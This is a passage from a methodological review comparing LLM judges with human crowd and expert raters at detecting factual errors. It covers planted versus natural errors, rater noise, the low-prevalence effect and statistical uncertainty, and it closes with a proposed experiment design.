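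Even without a referee, the rate of agreement limits how large the gap can be. Two raters who give the same yes-or-no verdict 90% of the time can't differ in accuracy by more than 10 points. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed with one annotator on 90% of about 100 claims and with another on 95% of a different sample, so it can't have been much better or worse than either annotator on those claims. GPT-5.2 objected to 12 claims that the first annotator had accepted. The paper attributes this to GPT-5.2 applying the rule against overstated claims more strictly in borderline cases, but without a referee it is hard to say whether GPT-5.2 or the annotator was right.

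### Marking the exact words that are wrong

In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked six models, and crowd workers who had passed a qualification test, to mark errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that models had written from data. Raters had to mark the faulty words, so they couldn't get credit for objecting to the wrong part of a text. The researchers checked a sample of the marks and judged 49.5% of the models' marks correct, compared with 45% of the crowd workers'.

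The two samples aren't quite comparable. Half of the models' marks came from a harder task, finding propaganda techniques in news articles, which probably lowered the models' figure. The researchers didn't know which model had made each mark, but they checked the human marks as a separate batch, so they may have known which marks were human. Only one researcher judged each mark.

This check also doesn't directly measure missed errors, because it covers only the marks that raters made. But only about half of the text in the models' correct marks overlapped with anything the crowd workers had marked, regardless of error type, which suggests that both sides missed a lot.

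In Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood's *Real-World Summarization* (2025), models and crowd workers marked errors in short hotel descriptions that a model had written for a travel website. GPT-4o marked far too many passages, 556 compared with 320 and 315 for two sets of crowd workers, and its reasons often made no sense. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, marked far too few, although the errors it did mark were real. Google's Gemma 3 came closest to the crowd's mix of error types but marked only 178 passages.

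The crowd workers weren't a reliable standard either. Domain experts reviewed 60 of their marks and found no real error in 32. Schmidtová and colleagues think that workers who couldn't quickly find a fact in a long hotel description assumed it was missing. Only 24% of the workers passed two attention checks, one of which was a false claim that a hotel in Dubai had views of the Hudson River. Gemma 3 and o3-mini passed. The workers who failed didn't necessarily overlook that claim, because many workers marked too much text. The experts didn't review the models' marks in the same way, so the study can't show whether GPT-4o was more accurate than the crowd.

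### Where planted and natural errors give different results

In the simplest comparison, the gap appears both with planted errors and with errors that models made themselves. Mitchell and colleagues found GPT-4 more accurate than crowd workers at recognizing answers with factual errors, and Wu and Aji found that it penalized major planted errors much more heavily. Hosking and colleagues' crowd raters also reported far fewer natural errors than the researchers did. GPT-5's lead over the medical annotators resembles the lead of OpenAI's models over programmers, and in both cases the models also raised more false alarms.

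The results differ more from those with planted errors when the people are better trained or the original labels are better. CriticGPT's lead over programmers was smaller on naturally occurring bugs, and Nahum and colleagues' models were no more accurate overall than the original labels. These differences may have little to do with whether the errors were planted, because the people and the tasks also changed.

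People's mistakes also go in a different direction. In most of the planted-error experiments, people missed errors and seldom complained about sound text, but the TREC judges and the hotel annotators often complained when nothing was wrong. The task probably explains this. Someone who carelessly checks an answer for mistakes will tend to miss them, while someone who skims a long source for support may miss it and report an error.

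All of these comparisons asked raters directly about accuracy or support, so they mostly measure whether raters detect errors, not how much they penalize them. None of them has a result comparable to Wu and Aji's finding that GPT-4 often preferred a long answer with several minor errors to a short correct one.

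## What these experiments can say about the size of the gap

Based on Wu and Aji's ratings, GPT-4 would choose a correct answer over one with several major errors 97% of the time, and crowd workers 59% of the time. This gap of 38 percentage points is the closest this research comes to a single summary figure, but it comes from one model, one group of workers and 40 questions, and would change with any of them. Wu and Aji publish only the ratings, so the ratios, win rates and margins of error calculated from them below aren't their own results.

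### Noisier raters or different priorities

The crowd's small penalties have two possible explanations. Crowd workers may have had much the same priorities as GPT-4 but voted more erratically, or they may have cared less about facts.

One way to tell is to divide the penalty for major errors by the penalty for another fault, because the ratio stays the same if erratic voting shrinks every penalty by the same proportion.

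| Penalty for major errors divided by penalty for... | Crowd | Experts | Claude-1 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad grammar | 0.87 | 5.0 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Bad grammar, in short answers | 0.67 | 1.1 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Being short | 0.55 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

The crowd and GPT-4 both penalized major factual errors about 0.87 times as heavily as grammatical errors (66/76 and 621/711), so by this comparison the crowd looks like a noisier GPT-4. The crowd looks much less concerned with facts when the comparison is with shortness, because it penalized major factual errors about half as heavily as shortness (66/121), while GPT-4 penalized them about 1.6 times as heavily (621/386).

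The experts probably cared more about facts than about grammar, but these results don't show how much more. The experts' ratio of 5.0 is unreliable because it divides 270 points for factual errors by 54 for grammar errors, and their ratings are too imprecise to distinguish 54 from zero. In short answers the ratio falls to 1.1.

Ratios also have a weakness, because some noise doesn't shrink all penalties by the same proportion. Someone who guesses on half of the comparisons can't choose the better answer more than 75% of the time, however bad the other one is, so guessing shrinks large penalties the most. A fairer test for guessing is to take how far each group's win rate rises above 50% and divide it by GPT-4's rise.

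| Fault, compared with a long correct answer | GPT-4 chooses the correct answer | Crowd does | Crowd's rise above 50%, as a share of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minor error | 60% | 52% | 26% |
| Several minor errors | 83% | 58% | 25% |
| Several major errors | 97% | 59% | 20% |
| Spelling mistakes | 82% | 57% | 22% |
| Bad grammar | 98% | 61% | 22% |
| Half the length | 90% | 67% | 42% |

The first five rows are very similar. A crowd that voted like GPT-4 about 22% of the time and guessed at random otherwise would produce nearly the same figures. The agreement statistics also fit this pattern. Claude-1's agreement with GPT-4 was 0.51, so a crowd that voted like Claude-1 22% of the time and guessed otherwise would have an agreement with GPT-4 of about 0.22 × 0.51, or 0.11. Wu and Aji found 0.11, though so close a match is partly luck.

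Random voting doesn't explain the effect of length. When Wu and Aji asked about accuracy alone, shortening a correct answer lowered its score by 93 points with the crowd and 42 with GPT-4. Random votes can only shrink a penalty, so crowd workers must have treated length as a sign of accuracy more than GPT-4 did. Most likely, noise accounts for most of the crowd's leniency towards factual errors, but the crowd also had a real preference for longer answers.

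Noise in human votes can come from differing values as well as careless guessing. If half the workers value accuracy and the other half value a friendly tone, their votes will offset each other even if everyone reads carefully. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found something like this with stories. Individual readers' preferences varied, while a model judge almost always preferred stories by reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In one matchup, people leaned towards the other model's stories, but the judge still chose the reasoning model's 95% of the time. People can more reasonably disagree about stories than about dates, but choosing between two chatbot answers involves taste as well as facts.

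### A method that separates noise from priorities

*Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) offers a better method than dividing penalties. Its data are reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Each review rates a paper's presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4 and gives an overall score from 1 to 10. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B had reviewed the same papers as the human reviewers.

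For each kind of reviewer, the method finds the rule that best predicts the overall score from the three ratings. It assumes only that a higher rating never lowers the overall score. Any variation in the overall score that the best rule doesn't predict counts as noise, and the distance between two rules measures how much the priorities of those two kinds of reviewer differ.

| | Noise | Distance from the human rule |
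|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 1.25 | |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.14 | 5.16 |

These are squared differences, so their square roots put GPT-4o's rule about 1 point from the human rule and Llama's about 2.3 points away. Llama's ratings were about as noisy as people's, but its rule was very different, which a study that measured only noise would have missed.

Applying the method to planted errors would require an overall verdict and separate ratings from the same rater on the same answer, which Wu and Aji didn't collect. The method also can't detect when a rater overlooks an error, because the rater will then give the answer high marks for accuracy and a high overall score, which are consistent with each other. Kitch and Shah point out that the noise they measure includes differences of opinion between reviewers. Only repeated judgments by the same person could separate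 those differences from erratic scoring.

They also prove that a weighted sum can rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance when the criteria interact, so one weight per fault may misrepresent a rater's priorities. In reviews from 2026, a one-point improvement on one criterion raised the overall score by about 0.4 points if the other criteria were weak and 1.2 if they were strong. Something similar seems to happen with factual errors. Major errors took 621 points off a long answer but only 386 off a short one when GPT-4 judged, and 66 and 33 when the crowd did. A penalty measured on excellent answers may therefore be too large for mediocre ones.

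### The mix of errors

The 38-point gap applies only to answers with several major errors. For several minor errors, the gap between GPT-4 and the crowd is 25 points, and for a single minor error it is 7. To apply these figures to real answers, a developer would have to weight them by how common each kind of error is:

gap = Σ w_k × (judge's win rate_k − people's win rate_k).

Here w_k is the share of flawed answers with errors of kind k, and each win rate is how often the rater chooses the correct answer. If 90% of flawed answers have one minor error and 10% have several major ones, the gap is 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 38, or about 10 points. With an even mix, it is about 22 points. The experiment didn't measure how common each kind of error is, so its results are consistent with either gap.

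The formula doesn't cover kinds of error that the experiment left out. Wu and Aji tested answers with one minor error and answers with about three major ones, but none with a single major error. An otherwise sound answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine belongs in neither group, and developers probably worry most about this kind of flawed answer.

Reweighting also assumes that planted errors are as easy to notice as natural errors of the same kind. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states a similar condition: correcting for a judge's mistakes gives an unbiased result only if the judge behaves the same way on the answers used to measure its error rates as on those it will evaluate. Differences in length, style or type of prompt could break that condition.

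Any estimate of how many mistakes a judge misses depends on whether it catches natural mistakes as often as planted ones. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI system that looks for mistakes in published AI papers. The system found 60% of 90 planted mistakes, ranging from 54% of wrong cross-references to 67% of mathematical mistakes. In 60 real papers it reported 316 possible mistakes, and human checkers confirmed 263. If it also catches 60% of natural mistakes, those papers contained about 440. If natural mistakes are harder to find and it catches only 40%, they contained about 660. We can't determine which estimate is closer from the planted mistakes alone.

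### GPT-4 as author and judge

When GPT-4 planted the errors that it later judged, it was prompted to list and justify each one. It could therefore plant only errors that it could recognize as errors, at least at the time. A model often fails to recognize the mistakes it makes naturally, and this procedure would rarely produce mistakes of that kind.

Claude-1 provides a partial check because it hadn't written the answers. If GPT-4's whole advantage over Claude-1 came from judging its own work, removing that advantage would reduce the headline gap from 38 points to 28. The true correction is probably smaller, since GPT-4 may have been the better judge.

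However, Claude-1's factual knowledge may overlap considerably with GPT-4's. Mitchell and colleagues' comparison is better evidence that GPT-4's lead in detecting errors doesn't depend on having planted them. In it, GPT-4 was about 21 points more accurate than crowd workers at judging whether another model's answers contained errors.

### Screening the errors

Researchers often discard planted errors that seem too easy or that a checker doesn't recognize. This can create a gap between people and models where none existed. Suppose researchers plant 100 errors, and a model catches 90% of one half and 30% of the other, while people catch 60% of each half. People and the model both catch 60% of the full set, but discarding either half would leave a 30-point gap between them.

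If the researchers keep only the errors that the model misses on a first attempt, about 5 remain from the easy half and 35 from the hard half. On a second attempt the model would catch about 15 of these 40 errors, or 38%, while people would still catch 60%, so screening has produced a 22-point advantage for people. Keeping only the errors that a person misses would likewise give the model an advantage, provided that people and the model find different errors hard.

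Screening the planted errors can strengthen or weaken a result, depending on which side the screening favors. OpenAI's contractors screened their planted bugs against a model critic, which probably reduced the models' lead, but the models still caught more of the bugs than people did. Son and colleagues discarded errors that human reviewers couldn't identify, which would favor people in any later comparison.

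Tang and Qu's results on pairs of sentences show that screening by a person isn't neutral either. The pairs that a single human judge flagged were 13.7 points harder for language models than the others, even though most of the remaining judges supported those pairs' labels. Whichever model did the screening, the pairs it flagged were harder still. On their French set, every model they tested scored higher after screening by a model than after screening by people, by 3.4 points on average, but the order of the models hardly changed. Screening therefore seems to distort estimates of how well models perform more than it distorts their ranking.

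Researchers still have to remove items that aren't errors, which they can do by checking each item against a source. They can then report results for both the easy and the difficult errors instead of deleting either.

### How common the errors are

Six of Wu and Aji's 12 kinds of answer contained factual errors, so 51 of the 66 pairings (77%) included at least one such answer. About half of the clinical texts in MEDEC contained an error. In ordinary rating work, serious errors may be much rarer, and people tend to miss things they seldom see.

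The evidence comes mainly from people searching images, such as X-rays of luggage. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer can raise the miss rate from 10% to 30–40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage search in which misses increased fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

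People seem to demand more evidence before they flag something, which raises the criterion c, but their ability to tell targets from other objects, d′, stays roughly the same. At a neutral criterion, a rater with a d′ of 1.5 misses 23% of errors and wrongly flags 23% of sound answers. If c rises to 0.5, the same rater misses 40% of errors and wrongly flags 11% of sound answers.

Adding raters doesn't necessarily help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When only 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of those images on average. Taking the majority verdict of seven students made the miss rate slightly worse, because a majority vote amplifies whichever verdict is more common.

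Crowd raters might not behave the same way, because feedback seems to matter a lot. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which the effect disappeared when people weren't told whether they were right. In some classification tasks it even reversed, and people began to object to milder cases as clear ones became rare. Crowd raters often get no feedback, but neither did Epping's students in the main part of the experiment. The students did know how rare the cancerous cells were, which suggests that the effect depends on people's expectations.

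Rating platforms can also shape those expectations by accident. Many mix in test items with known answers to check the workers. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app in which 20% of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. Users missed 35–40% of the cancerous cells when 20% of the test items also showed one. When half of the test items did, users missed fewer but raised more false alarms.

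A model judge given each answer in a separate session can't learn from earlier answers that errors are rare. An experiment full of errors may therefore make people look better relative to the model than they would in ordinary work. This is an extrapolation from images to text, and nobody seems to have tested it with factual errors in chatbot answers.

### How uncertain the figures are

GPT-4 and the crowd each made only 80 direct comparisons between long correct answers and long answers with major errors. If these comparisons had given the win rates that the ratings imply, the 95% range for the 38-point gap would be about 27 to 49 points. This range treats the 80 comparisons as independent, but they cover only 40 questions, each with the answers shown in both orders. If the second order added no new information, the range would be 22 to 54 points. In either case, the gap is clearly real,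 but its size is uncertain by a factor of about two.

For one minor error, the same calculation gives a range from −8 to 22 points, so the 7-point gap could easily be zero. The ratings are more precise because each draws on 880 comparisons. But that precision depends on the Elo formula's assumption that a single rating for each kind of answer can predict the result of every pairing. The experts made about three direct comparisons for each pairing, which is too few to check that assumption.

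Paying for more votes on the same questions would have helped only up to a point, because some errors are more obvious than others and the gap will differ from question to question. If the standard deviation of the gap across questions is 30 points, 40 questions leave a margin of error of about 9 points either way, even with unlimited votes. With 400 questions, the margin falls to about 3 points.

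### Which people and which judge

Wu and Aji's crowd workers and experts differed in both training and time spent, so we can't say which made the experts stricter. The choice of raters matters even without planted errors. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) studied a public dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had compared the same pairs of answers. When the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, the groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

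Three model judges agreed with the crowd's choices more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 points. How well a judge "agrees with humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the developer hired. This may not hold for factual errors, where GPT-4's penalties were much closer to the experts' than to the crowd's.

The judge's settings mattered even more. Reversing the order of the answers reversed the judges' preferences in 24% to 45% of Jha's comparisons. One judge agreed with its own earlier verdicts only 47% of the time when the prompt asked for a different verdict format but was otherwise the same. Jha ran fairly small models on a single computer, and larger ones may be more consistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that repeated runs of the same judge agreed 86% of the time, compared with 76% for different judges. Running one judge many times therefore gives false certainty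 about model judges in general.

Access to information can matter more than all of this. In FBI, changing GPT-4-Turbo's prompt and giving it a reference answer changed its miss rate for factual errors by up to 65 points, much more than the 38-point gap between GPT-4 and the crowd, although the two figures measure different things. Giving people a search engine and enough paid time to use it might make a similar difference, but none of these experiments varied pay, time and search access for people while giving a model judge the same material.

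### An experiment that would estimate the gap

A better experiment would measure the gap between a specific group of human raters and a specific model judge. For example, a developer might want to know what would change if a particular model judge replaced its crowd workers in rating a chatbot's answers to everyday questions in English.

1. **Estimate the mix of errors.** Draw a random sample of the chatbot's real answers. Specialists with sources and plenty of time check a few hundred of them and record the kind, number and severity of the errors.
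2. **Make two kinds of matched pair.** In some pairs, people and models that won't be judges plant errors in sound answers, following the mix from step 1. In others, a specialist corrects a natural error and changes nothing else. If the penalties differ between the two kinds of pair, the planted errors aren't realistic enough.
3. **Check every error against sources.** Nobody drops an error because a person or a model failed to spot it.
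4. **Add control edits.** Each one matches an error in size and position.
5. **Hide the location of the error.** Raters never see the two versions side by side. Each version competes against the same third answer to the question, and no person sees more than one version.
6. **Use the real working conditions.** People get the pay, time limit and feedback that the developer normally provides, and the judge gets its normal prompt. In a second condition, both get the same sources, and people get paid time to read them.
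7. **Vary how common errors are.** One group of people sees errors at their natural rate, and another sees them in half of the comparisons.
8. **Separate the reasons for a miss.** After choosing, raters score accuracy on another page and then mark anything false. Some people judge the same items again a week later, which shows how much of the noise comes from individuals changing their minds.
9. **Test several judges.** The main result is for the judge that the developer plans to use, but other models, both answer orders and at least two output formats show how far it depends on that choice.

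A model could make step 1 cheaper. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, combine a small set of human labels with a much larger set of labels from a model judge. The human labels show how often the judge catches flawed answers and how often it raises false alarms. In its simplest form, the correction is

share of flawed answers = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

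If a judge flags 30% of all answers, catches 60% of the flawed ones and flags 10% of the sound ones, the true share of flawed answers is (30 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 40%. Shen and colleagues also keep the catch and false-alarm rates within ranges that the human labels make plausible, which helps when there are few labels. They can estimate the rates separately for different groups of answers, because a judge may be reliable on history and poor on medicine.

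The penalty for each kind of error is the win rate of the control edit minus the win rate of the flawed version, both against the third answer. The gap is then

gap = Σ w_k × (judge's penalty_k − people's penalty_k),

with the shares w_k from step 1. A gap of zero would mean that the judge and the crowd workers penalize errors equally on average, though they could still differ on particular kinds.

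The number of questions depends on how precise the answer has to be. With Q questions and R ratings of each version from each group, the 95% margin of error is at most about

1.96 × √((0.09 + 1/R) / Q).

The 0.09 allows the gap to vary between questions with a standard deviation of 30 points, which is a guess. The 1/R covers the four win rates, each of which has a variance of at most 0.25/R. A margin of 5 points would then require:

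| Ratings of each version, per group | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,680 |
| 5 | about 450 |
| 20 | about 215 |

With five ratings per version, people would make 4,500 comparisons, half with the flawed version and half with the control edit. At three minutes each, that is 225 hours of work, which many developers could fund. The natural-rate condition would take five times as long. If only one comparison in ten contains a planted error, collecting the same 2,250 ratings of flawed answers takes 22,500 comparisons and 1,125 hours. A margin of 5 points for each kind of error separately would take about 450 questions per kind.

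The researchers should publish every individual judgment, labeled with the type of error. A hospital and a homework website have different mixes of errors, and each could then put its own share of each type into the formula without repeating the experiment.
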